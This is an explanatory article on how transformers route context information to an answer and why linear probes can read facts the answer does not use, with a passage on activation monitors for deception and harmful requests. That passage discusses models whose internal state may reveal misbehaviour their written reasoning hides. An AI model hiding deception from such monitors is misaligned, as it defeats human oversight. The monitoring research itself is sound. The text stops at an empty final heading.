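# When information inside a language model's context does not reach its answer

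## How a language model turns a context into an answer, and what a probe reads

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text, its context, and predicts what comes next. If the text ends in a question, the prediction is an answer. The context often contains the information needed to answer, in a document the user pasted or in a line the model wrote earlier. Researchers can sometimes easily read the relevant fact from the network's internal numbers at the word that states it, even though the model's answer contradicts that fact.

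A prompt might begin "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." and later include a question about Laura's job. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained small classifiers on a model's internal state at individual tokens of such sentences, and used the classifiers' outputs to reconstruct who has which job. The model might still answer that Laura is the nurse. Feng and colleagues report this kind of split, in which the internal record is faithful to the prompt but the answer is not, in several settings, including gender bias. The classifiers and the answer draw on the same run of the same network, but they can disagree, mostly because they take their input from different places in it.

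### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The splits are not always intuitive. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, each vector has 1,600 entries and there are 48 layers.

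Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream. The paper describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps whatever one layer writes available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

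Every layer makes two updates, one by attention and one by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write them roughly as follows, with $x_i^{l}$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, and leaving aside some rescaling:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}\left(x_1^{l-1}, \dots, x_i^{l-1}\right)$$

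$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}^{l}\left(x_i^{\text{mid}}\right)$$

Attention is the only part of the layer that takes in vectors from several positions at once. The MLP, two matrices with a non-linear step between them, takes in only the vector at position $i$. It can work on what the stream at "physicist" already holds, for instance by adding associations the model learned in training, but it cannot move any of that information to another position.

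### Attention and the causal mask

Earlier networks for language already used attention, mostly alongside recurrent networks, which work through a text one position after another. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the recurrence and introduced the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, together with the version of attention described here. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices and so gets a query, a key and a value for that position. The query at one position, multiplied with the key at another, gives a score for how well the two match. The scores become weights, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

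$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing with $d_k$. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and sum to one.

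Since the weights share a fixed total, more weight on one position leaves less for the others. If three tokens have scaled scores of 4, 1 and 1, the first gets a weight of about 0.91 and the others get about 0.045 each. With a thousand more tokens that score 1, the weight on the first falls to about 0.02, although its score is still 4.

A layer runs many such heads in parallel (eight in the original transformer), each with its own matrices, and adds their outputs to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe a head as moving information from one token's residual stream to another's. They also consider a model with no layers, where no information can move between positions. Such a model can only guess the next token from the current one, as in "Obama" after "Barack".

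Each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. A causal mask enforces this by setting the score for every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes that position's weight zero. So the vector at "physicist" is the same whether the prompt goes on to ask about Laura's job or about the weather. The selection of what is relevant therefore has to happen later, at positions that come after the question.

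### The answer position

After the last layer, a final matrix $W_U$, the unembedding, turns a vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax makes these into probabilities. For a prompt of $n$ tokens and a model of $L$ layers,

$$\text{logits} = x_n^{L}\, W_U$$

The model computes a prediction like this at every position, but only the prediction at the last position determines what it writes next. The last token of the prompt is therefore the answer position. A content token is a token where the text states the information in question or where the model works it out.

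*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) uses a test prompt in which one line sets KEY1 to "apple". A few hundred filler tokens or more follow, then a line that sets KEY2 to "banana", then more filler. The prompt ends by asking for KEY1, with "KEY1 =" and an opening bracket. "Apple" is the content token and the bracket is the answer position. At "apple", the output layer only predicts the next token. The answer comes from the final-layer vector at the bracket. That vector started as the embedding of a punctuation mark, so it contains information about either fruit only if attention copied it there in some layer.

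The same holds for any fact at any other position: it can matter to the answer only if attention carries it to the answer position, directly or by way of tokens in between. Researchers call this movement routing. A classifier attached to the content token needs none of it, and so it can be right about Laura while the answer is wrong. (Karim and colleagues attach theirs to the bracket itself, which is a different test. If the correct value is still readable there, it has arrived, and the fault lies somewhere between that vector and the choice of word.)

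When an answer is several tokens long, the model appends each token to the text and runs again. The answer position moves one token to the right each time, and the earlier answer tokens become ordinary context. Content tokens can therefore be in text the model itself wrote, such as a step of written reasoning.

### Depth as a deadline

Whether a feature can reach a later token depends on the layer where it forms as well as on distance along the text. In the update formula, attention at layer $l$ takes as input the vectors from layer $l-1$. If a feature first forms at layer 20 of a 32-layer model, only attention in layers 21 to 32 can copy it to a later token, because the inputs to earlier layers don't yet contain it.

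Information can also reach the right position in too late a layer for the model to use it. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) studies prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model can identify the performer, John Lennon, at the word "Imagine". It then needs his identity at the last word, "is", with enough layers left to look up his spouse.

A feature that forms at a content token only in the last layer cannot reach any later position, because no attention layer remains above it. A classifier trained on that layer's vector could detect the feature perfectly even though the feature has no path to the answer. The exception is text the model is writing itself, where the final-layer vector is used to choose the next word, and that word becomes input to the first layer on the next run. If the model writes out "John Lennon", all its layers can then process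 the name.

### What a linear probe is

The small classifiers in these experiments are probes. A linear probe takes an activation, meaning the vector $x$ at one chosen layer and position, and computes

$$p(x) = \sigma\left(w^{\top}x + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and $b$ is an offset. The result is a number between 0 and 1 that we can treat as the probability that a property holds, such as that a statement is true.

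To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the model, save the activations, and adjust $w$ and $b$, but not the model's own weights, until the probe's predictions fit the labels as well as possible. The usual measure of fit is cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes most. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) did this with simple true and false statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", using the activation at the punctuation mark that ends each statement. It also used a cruder method without optimisation, which sets $w$ to the average activation for the true statements minus the average for the false ones.

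The probe is then tested on examples it has not seen. This test is needed because activations have thousands of entries, and when there are more entries than training examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels, even random ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) share no prompts between training, validation and test data, and they also make the test prompts differ in kind from the training prompts. Ferrando and colleagues describe a further control, which is to train the same sort of probe on randomised labels to see how much of its success comes from the probe learning the task by itself. Information is decodable if a probe recovers it on held-out examples better than chance and better than such controls. Probe accuracy does not show whether the model uses that information, because it measures a correlation between activations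 and labels.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a language model's architecture more or less requires features to be readable along a single direction. Attention heads copy content through a linear map, and the unembedding is also linear. For such a map to pick up a feature in many different contexts, the feature has to lie along the same direction each time, where a linear probe can find it too. The argument seems sound for features that pass through those maps, but it applies less to features used only by the non-linear steps inside an MLP. A linear probe that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent.

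The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect ranking. If three deceptive texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the probe ranks five of the six deceptive-honest pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but anyone who deploys the probe still has to choose one, and that choice sets the rate of false alarms.

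### Reading with the model's own vocabulary, and intervening

A probe is one kind of readout, which is a procedure that extracts information from activations at a stated layer and position. The model's output layer is another, and researchers can also apply it to earlier layers. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) multiplied the vectors from GPT-2's middle layers by the matrix normally applied only to the last layer, and got a ranked list of words for every layer. This method, called the logit lens, needs no training. For example, in a text that repeats a phrase and should continue with a second "plasma", the word ranks first only in the very last layers.

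That does not show the earlier layers had lost the word. The lens picks up what already points towards an output token, and nostalgebraist warned from the start that the activations probably contain other things. Lincroft and colleagues add that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks high in the middle layers.

Lenses and probes only observe activations, so researchers have to change an activation to find out whether it affects the output. In patching, they save an activation from one run and substitute it for the corresponding activation in another. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the vector at one layer and position is saved and inserted while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the output shifts from "Rome" to "Paris", that vector contained enough of the difference between the prompts to change the answer.

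Ablation instead removes a component's output, by overwriting it with zeros or with its average over many prompts, or removes a single direction $u$ of length one, by replacing $x$ with $x - (x \cdot u)\,u$. In the KEY1 prompt, we could delete the output of a single attention head at the opening bracket that ends the prompt and check whether the model still answers "apple". Either outcome can be hard to interpret. Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeros can push the network into states it never enters in normal use, and that other components sometimes compensate for the missing one.

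### Why the gap matters for monitoring

Developers want to run probes on live systems as activation monitors, which flag harmful requests or deceptive replies. One of their two reasons is cost. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that checking every conversation with a second model of similar ability could double the cost, while a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. Their work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes would save this money even if activations held no information beyond what a careful reader could get from the text.

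The more ambitious reason for using probes is that a model's activations may contain information that its output leaves out. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) describe the hope that a model's internal state might reveal misbehaviour that the model doesn't mention, even when its written reasoning is misleading or missing. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses probes meant to detect deception that the model never puts into words. Oldfield and colleagues also cite recent studies that cast doubt on this premise, in which predictors with access to activations did not consistently outperform predictors given only the text.

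The architecture allows a model to hold information that its answer doesn't use. By the end of a 1,000-token prompt, the GPT-2 model described above has produced 48,000 layer outputs, and the output layer computes the first token of the answer from only one of them. A fact that a probe reads from any of the others may or may not have affected the answer, and the probe's score would be the same either way.

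## How attention carries information to the answer position

When a model answers correctly from its context, attention has carried the relevant fact to the answer position. For example, a prompt might say that Alice is in the capital of France and Bob is in the capital of Thailand, then ask for Bob's city. In the early layers, the vector at "Thailand" gains information associated with the country and a marker that ties it to Bob. The vector at the answer position comes to encode that the question is about Bob's city. Attention heads there use this information to find the matching earlier token and copy the content of "Thailand", which the remaining layers turn into "Bangkok". Researchers have tested these steps in open models of up to 70 billion parameters, mostly by patching.

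### Enriching the content token

At the first layer, a content token's vector holds only the embedding of one token, which may be a fragment of a word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how a model rebuilds the whole word. They took words that Llama 2-7B normally processes as one token, split each in two, and compared the late-layer vector at the last fragment with the vector for the intact word. Some splits, such as "Po" plus "or" for "poor", produced nearly the same vector as the intact word, but others, such as "err" plus "or" for "error", did not match closely.

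They then patched activations from successful splits into failed ones. For pairs that share the last fragment, like these two, replacing the attention output of the model's second layer closed 53% of the gap. For pairs that share the first fragment, the same patch closed only 1%, while replacing the output of that layer's MLP closed 53%. So attention brings in a signal from the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the fragment already there. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and MLPs had these same roles in twelve models, with the process spread over one to ten layers.

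If this stage fails, the information is lost before the model reaches any question. When "advanced" is split into "advance" and "d", Llama 2-7B predicts continuations such as "raft", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word, as in "draft".

### Binding a name to its attribute

A complete vector for "Thailand" is still not enough, because the model must also represent that Thailand goes with Bob and France with Alice. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model adds a matching tag to both members of a pair. For the $k$-th pair, with entity $e$ (a name) and attribute $a$ (a country), the activations are roughly

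$$Z_E = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_A = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

The lexical part $f$ depends on the word, and the binding part $b$ depends only on the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose binding part matches Bob's.

The two parts can't be observed separately, but Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between two tags. They subtracted the average activation at the first country from the average at the second, over 500 samples, so that the particular countries cancelled out. They then added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two tags. LLaMA-30B's accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now assigned each person the other's country. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping the tags on both the names and the countries restored accuracy to at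 least 97%, as the formula predicts, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags seem fairly general. In a task with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones estimated from questions about coloured shapes, and the model still scored 71%, compared with 88% using tags from the original task and 33% by chance. But they also found a question-answering task in which the model binds in another way, so the mechanism isn't universal.

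Tags can also be too similar. With two pairs whose tags lay close together, accuracy dropped to about 50%, the level of a guess. Both countries would still be readable at their own tokens in such a case, and a probe for either one would give no warning. (The propositional probes that recover who has which job have to solve this pairing problem too.)

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten binding tasks, reports that in longer lists, lookup by position works well for the first and last items but becomes diffuse in the middle. Models supplement it with two mechanisms that give sharper signals. The lexical mechanism finds an item by its partner word, and the reflexive mechanism goes directly to the item wanted.

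### The request at the answer position

Content tokens can't use a question that comes after them, so the answer position has to get the request separately. Variengien and Winsor (2025) isolated this step by patching in *Look Before You Leap*. Suppose prompt A contains a story set in Valencia and asks for the city, while prompt B contains a story about Bob in Paris and asks for the character's name. We run the model on B, but at one layer we replace the vector at the last position with the one from A.

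In Pythia-2.8B, which has 32 layers, the result depends on the layer patched. Patching before layer 13 changes nothing, and the model still answers "Bob". Patching after layer 27 makes it give A's answer, "Valencia". Around layers 15 and 16, it answers "Paris", the answer to A's question based on B's story, as reliably as it answers ordinary prompts. At that depth, the last vector encodes a request for a city, and the later layers retrieve the city from whatever context they have.

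Variengien and Winsor tested 18 models on tasks ranging from translation to code, and found this pattern in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. The pattern also held when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other, so the vector must represent the meaning of the question rather than its place in the text. The main exception was a simple pattern-copying task in large models.

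In Pythia-2.8B on this task, the answer position collects the content between about layer 16 and layer 27, which also gives a rough limit on how late in the network the content can become available and still be used.

A model can answer the wrong request even when the information in its context is intact. Variengien and Winsor inserted distracting text that made Pythia-12B answer something unrelated, which cut its accuracy to 15.5%. Patching in the request from a single trusted prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%. The patch supplied nothing about the story, so that information must already have been available at the story's own tokens.

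### Heads that fetch the answer

The heads that do the copying are a small minority. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for them with needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide one sentence in a long unrelated text and ask for it. One such sentence recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. A head gets credit for a token if, at the moment the model writes that token, the head's strongest attention falls on the same token in the hidden sentence. With $k$ for the set of tokens in the sentence and $g_h$ for the tokens that head $h$ copies,

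$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

Wu and colleagues averaged each head's retrieval score over about 600 tests per model, with contexts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and roughly half or more scored exactly zero. Disabling the 50 strongest retrieval heads pushed every tested model below 50 on the needle test, while disabling random heads lowered scores much less. Disabling retrieval heads also cut a Mistral model's score on questions about news articles by up to 23.1%. Retrieval heads matter for written reasoning too, because the model has to retrieve information from the question and from its own earlier steps.

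With the strongest retrieval heads disabled, a model might still retrieve the sandwich but omit Dolores Park, which suggests that different heads carry different parts of the sentence. With no heads disabled, models sometimes invented an answer, and in those cases the retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the context. In other errors, the heads were active but attended to the wrong passage.

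The score counts only literal copying, so it can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the answer paraphrases the text (*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, 2025). Some heads are also very specialised. In Pythia-2.8B, Variengien and Winsor found heads that attend to the city in a story and raise its logit only if it is a particular city, such as Cusco. The set of heads used to answer a general request can therefore change with the content.

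### Relays through intermediate tokens

Information often takes several steps to reach the answer. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models short texts about seven boxes. A text might state that the peach is in Box 1 and end with "Box 1 contains the". By patching individual heads in CodeLlama-13B, they identified this chain:

| Where the heads act | Layers | What they do |
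|---|---|---|
| The first "1" | Early | Attend to the phrase about the peach and collect the peach's position |
| The second "1", in the closing phrase | Middle | Attend to the first "1" and copy that position |
| The final "the" | Middle | Attend to the second "1" and copy the position again |
| The final "the" | Late | Attend to "peach" and raise its logit |

For most of the steps, attention carries the location of "peach" in the context rather than the word itself. A probe trained to detect "peach" at the final token could therefore fail in the middle layers even though the model is working correctly. Each step also has to happen in a later layer than the one before, so passing information through intermediate positions uses up layers, and two-step questions need even more.

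Other studies show information moving between tokens in similar ways. Busigin and Pinter found that in words split into three to six fragments, the middle fragments pass signals along to the last one. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, gave LLaMA 2 models true or false evidence about 50 facts, such as a film director's occupation, and then a question. They trained probes on the question's tokens to distinguish the two kinds of evidence. In lower layers, the signal was strongest at the director's name and at "occupation". In higher layers, it was as strong or stronger at less relevant tokens such as "What". In principle, a head at the answer position could then pick up the evidence from the question without attending to the original passage. Ju and colleagues only used probes, so their results don't show which path the model uses.

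### Running summary or lookup on demand

A model could instead keep a running summary of the situation, ready for any question. If the text described seven boxes, a single vector near the end would hold the contents of all seven. Tang and colleagues tested for this on texts in which objects go into boxes, come out and move between them. They trained linear probes at the final "the", which comes after the text has named the box being asked about.

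Probes that predicted which box each object was in stayed below 0.3 accuracy for objects the text had mentioned, where chance was about 0.12. Probes that predicted whether an object was in the box named in the question reached almost 0.9, where chance was 0.5. The same vector also contained good information about which objects the text had mentioned. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The model did not seem to process the changes in order from layer to layer either. If it had, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but Tang and colleagues found no such sequence. The model apparently gathers the relevant statements in parallel once it reaches the question.

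A linear probe that finds nothing is weak evidence, and CodeLlama-13B often gets texts with several changes wrong. The mistakes that Tang and colleagues predicted from the mechanism are more convincing evidence. When an object is removed from a box in the text, the model marks the removal at both the object's name and the box number, and probes can read both marks. Erasing the mark at the object's name brought the object back into the model's answers, but erasing the mark at the box number had no such effect. The model therefore doesn't use the mark at the box number, although that mark would identify which box the removal applies to.

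If the model relies only on the object's mark, removing an object from one box should make the model omit it from every box. Tang and colleagues tested this with texts that put a hat in Box 3, gave the instruction "Remove the hat from Box 0" and then asked about Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the hat in 84% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Cancelling the mark at a single layer restored the hat in 66% of CodeLlama's failures and 59% of Llama's. A model that kept an accurate summary of each box should not make this mistake.

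### What the word stores and what the question adds

If models look things up on demand, a probe at the answer position may find information that is there only because the prompt calls for it. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) used spelling to distinguish this from information that is present without a question. They trained probes to predict, for example, the last letter of "cat". One set read the word's own tokens in a sentence that contained no question, and another read the end of the prompt "The last letter of the word 'cat' is". They used 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and measured how far the probes' accuracy exceeded that of simple predictors based on facts such as the word's length and the letters it contains.

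The word's tokens held information about the first, last and most frequent letter in every model. About 70% of this information was already in the token embedding, before any layer had run, and the amount did not grow reliably with model size. Asking the question added a signal at the answer position that grew with model size, and this growth came entirely from later layers. For the last letter, about 70% of the added signal depended on asking specifically about the last letter, and a different spelling question about the same word contributed little.

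In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the probe for the last letter scored 0.26 above the baseline at the answer position and 0.31 at the word. In Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, it scored higher at the answer position, 0.43 compared to 0.34 at the word. The difference was even clearer for the word's length, which was not linearly readable at the word. With three worked examples in the prompt, the probe for length scored 0.38 above the baseline at the answer position.

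If the late signal is stronger than the one the probe reads at the word, it can't be a plain copy. Acharya and colleagues leave open whether the later layers compute something new, combine the word's fragments or only put existing information into a form that a linear probe can read. They avoid the word "routing" for this reason, and they don't claim that the model uses either signal. A gap between probe scores at two positions is therefore hard to interpret by itself. In small models, the lower score at the answer position could mean that information was lost on the way or that its format changed.

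### Dilution in long contexts

As a context grows, the softmax leaves less weight for the right token, and a simple formula gives the size of the loss. Suppose the matching key scores $D$ above the other $n-1$ keys, which all score the same. Its weight is

$$w = \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D} + n - 1}$$

With $D=5$, the match counts for about 148 ordinary tokens. That is plenty among 100 tokens and almost nothing among 100,000:

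| Tokens in context | Weight if $D=5$ | Weight if $D=8$ | Weight if $D=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | 0.029 | 0.62 |

To keep half the weight on the match, $D$ must equal $\ln(n-1)$, which is 4.6 for 100 tokens and 11.5 for 100,000. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves a general version in which the margin needed in the worst case grows with the logarithm of the context length. This growth is slow, so a real head can keep the same weight on the match across ten times as many tokens by widening its margin by 2.3.

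The formula also usually overstates the problem in real contexts, because most tokens are very different from the relevant one and score far below it. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid statements such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B still answered at least 96% of questions correctly when the rest of the context was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% when the rest consisted of similar statements, some of which gave the river a different code.

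A larger margin over ordinary text doesn't help when other tokens match the request as well as the right one does. If there are $m$ such tokens, the right token's attention weight can't exceed $1/(m+1)$, even in a short context. Across five small models, Liu found that attention on the right statement fell from 0.51–0.77 in a short context to 0.17–0.31 among competing statements. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers got only slightly worse until this attention dropped to about 0.35, and then they worsened quickly. Liu did not intervene on attention, so the link between attention and answer quality is only a correlation.

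Attention heads must also put their weight somewhere when nothing matches. Often it goes to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. The retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues studied were probably attending to this token when the models hallucinated answers. Attending to a sink keeps a head from adding much irrelevant text to the residual stream, but it can't supply the missing fact.

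Attention can fail to carry the right information to the answer position when the context contains many documents. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to name the document that answers a query, using 256 documents at a time, then tested it with up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. Between 500 and 10,000 documents, the right document's share of the attention output in a late layer fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The output itself shrank by only 36%, so the answer position still received a substantial signal, but it came mostly from a mixture of wrong documents. On one dataset, the model's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%.

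Gollapudi and colleagues tried to make the margin grow with the context by multiplying every attention score by $s \ln N$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $s$ is a learned factor. In a simplified case where the right document leads the others by $\Delta$, its weight becomes

$$w \approx \frac{N^{s\Delta}}{N^{s\Delta} + N} = \frac{1}{1 + N^{1-s\Delta}}$$

and no longer vanishes as $N$ grows, provided that $s\Delta$ is above 1. This raised accuracy at 10,000 documents to roughly 17%. Restricting the later layers to the 256 documents with the highest attention scores raised it to 18.8%, close to the 20.2% of a conventional search model built on the same network. Even with the rescaled scores, the right document received only 1.9% of the attention in the layer they examined.

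## What counts as present but unused, and how to count it

Suppose a model answers the KEY1 prompt with "banana", while a probe finds the correct answer, "apple", in its activations. Researchers often call this information present but unused. Three different failures can produce it. Attention may never have carried "apple" away from its own token. "Apple" may have reached the answer position at a layer too late for the model to process it. Or it may have arrived in time but scored lower than "banana".

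### Three failures behind one wrong answer

In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) assigned unrelated words to the squares of a hidden grid and gave four open models the words along a long random walk through it. After enough steps, the activations at the words mirrored the layout of the grid. The models could reliably continue the walk when it was in their own half-finished reply, but they struggled when it was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens came before the answer. The activations at the walk's tokens represented the grid about equally well in both cases, so the likely explanation is that information about the grid didn't reach the answer in the second case. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert for a given context if it is decodable there but plays no causal role in the response.

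Information can also be present but arrive late. For two-step questions such as the one about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", Biran and colleagues recorded the first layer at which they could decode the intermediate name, John Lennon, at the word "Imagine". In LLaMA 3 8B, they could decode the name in 46% of the questions the model got right and 46% of those it got wrong, but it first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model was right and layer 11.9 when it was wrong. A probe at one late layer would have found no difference between the two groups.

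In the third failure, the model ranks a wrong answer above the correct one. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, asked Llama-3.2-1B how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples, and the model always answered 8. Probes at the answer position predicted the count almost perfectly from the first layer on, though a longer list also makes a longer prompt, so the probes may have tracked length rather than count. The logit lens showed "10" among the top five candidates in the last three layers, below "8".

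A candidate can be outranked even if the last vector separates it perfectly from its rival. The model prefers "apple" to "banana" only if

$$x_n^{L} \cdot \left(w_{\text{apple}} - w_{\text{banana}}\right) > 0$$

where the two $w$ are the columns of the unembedding matrix for those words. This difference is a single fixed direction. A probe learns its own direction from the labels, and *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that the two directions need not agree. If the vector separates the answers along a direction that the unembedding ignores, the probe succeeds and the model fails.

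### Where to put the probe

The three failures leave different traces, so a probe can tell them apart only if it covers more than one position and layer:

| Failure | Content token | Answer position, middle layers | Answer position, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to arrive | Decodable | Not decodable | Not decodable |
| Late arrival | Decodable, sometimes only in later layers | Not decodable | Sometimes decodable |
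| Outranked | Decodable | Decodable | Decodable, but a rival scores higher |

To show that information failed to reach the last token, researchers need a probe that fails there and one that succeeds at the content token, and ideally an intervention that supplies the missing information. The failed probe is not enough on its own, because the model may never have worked out the information, or may hold it in a form that a linear probe misses.

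What the probe predicts also matters. In *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures*, Lu, Gao and colleagues (2024) gave models 100 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. Even when the model answered wrongly, probes at the last token could tell almost perfectly which pair was relevant, a result they called "know but don't tell". However, the probes predicted the pair's place in the list, not the identifier itself. The model had apparently located the right pair, but information about the identifier may never have reached any later token.

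Karim and colleagues probed for the value itself at the answer position. When Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong candidate, their probe recovered the right one in 2% of cases at the embedding, 8% at a middle layer and 74% at the last layer, with chance at about 2%. So the value had reached the answer position in most of these cases. But they report no probe between layers 18 and 35, and the value could have become readable anywhere in that range, so late arrival remains possible.

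### Three denominators

If a model answers 300 of 1,000 four-option questions wrongly, and a probe picks the right option on 210 of those, the probe is right on 70% of the errors, but such cases make up only 21% of all questions. The phenomenon can therefore look common or fairly rare, depending on which figure a paper reports.

Some of the 210 are lucky guesses. If the probe can truly read the answer in a fraction $k$ of the errors and guesses evenly among the options in the rest, then

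$$0.70 = k + (1-k)\cdot 0.25, \qquad k = \frac{0.70 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.60$$

That leaves about 180 questions, or 18% of the total.

The assumption about guessing may not hold, because the model chose a wrong option in all these cases. A probe at the answer position may pick up the model's choice, and then its guesses are right less than 25% of the time and the correction removes too much. If the probe somehow avoided the model's choice, it would guess right a third of the time, and $k$ would be 0.55.

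The remaining denominator is the number of questions the probe gets right. To count these, we also need its results on the 700 questions the model got right. If the probe picks the right option on 665 of them, it is right on 875 questions in total, and the model is wrong on 210 of those, or 24%. Someone who trusts the probe can use this figure to estimate how often the model's answer will contradict it. Studies that test their probes only on the model's errors can't provide this figure.

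*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) includes counts that allow the same calculation. Its prompts assign one word to each of six names, add distracting text and ask for one of the words. Chance means naming one of the six words at random.

| Pythia-1.4B | After 1,000 training steps | After 143,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 400 | 400 |
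| Errors | 330 | 272 |
| Errors on which the probe is right | 75 | 225 |
| Share of errors | 23% | 83% |
| Share of errors, corrected for guessing | 7% | 79% |
| Share of all trials | 19% | 56% |

The correction hardly matters for the finished model but removes most of the effect in the early one.

Pythia-1.4B is also an extreme case. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) reports a median of 29% of errors across 14 models on a similar task with eight names, where chance was 12.5%. The same correction lowers this to about 19%.

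Rates per error are hardest to measure in the most accurate models because they make so few errors. Ravulapalli and colleagues decided in advance to report no rate for a model with fewer than 30 expected errors. Qwen2.5-14B answered 97.9% of questions correctly, which left about four errors in a test set of 200, so they left it out. Among the models with enough errors to measure, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher share of decodable errors. That is some reason to expect the effect in stronger models too, but it means extrapolating from models that fail often.

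Some studies measure how well answers are ranked instead of counting errors. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, collected about 1,000 candidate answers to each factual question and measured how often a score ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one. Scores from a probe ranked 40% more pairs correctly than scores from the model's output probabilities, on average across three models. This is a relative gain, like going from 50% of pairs to 70%, so it doesn't mean that models hide 40% of what they know. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

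### Most information goes unused

All these counts include only information that would have changed a wrong answer. Without that restriction, nearly everything in a context would count as present but unused. If a prompt gives the jobs of Greg and Laura and asks only about Laura, a probe can still detect that Greg is a nurse, though a good answer doesn't use that fact.

Irrelevant information even reaches the last token, where the model produces its answer. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies attention heads that fetch the same attributes of a person regardless of which attribute the prompt is about. With "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some head still brings "basketball" to the last token. A probe that found "basketball" there would be correct, even though the model should not give it as the answer.

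Information counts as present but unused only if the question calls for it and the answer is wrong or incomplete without it. Decodable information that leaves no trace in the output is not, by itself, a sign of malfunction or concealment. These conditions are easy to establish for KEY1 but harder when a monitor finds "this request is harmful" in the activations, because someone first has to decide what the model should have done with that information.

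### Measuring the loss in bits

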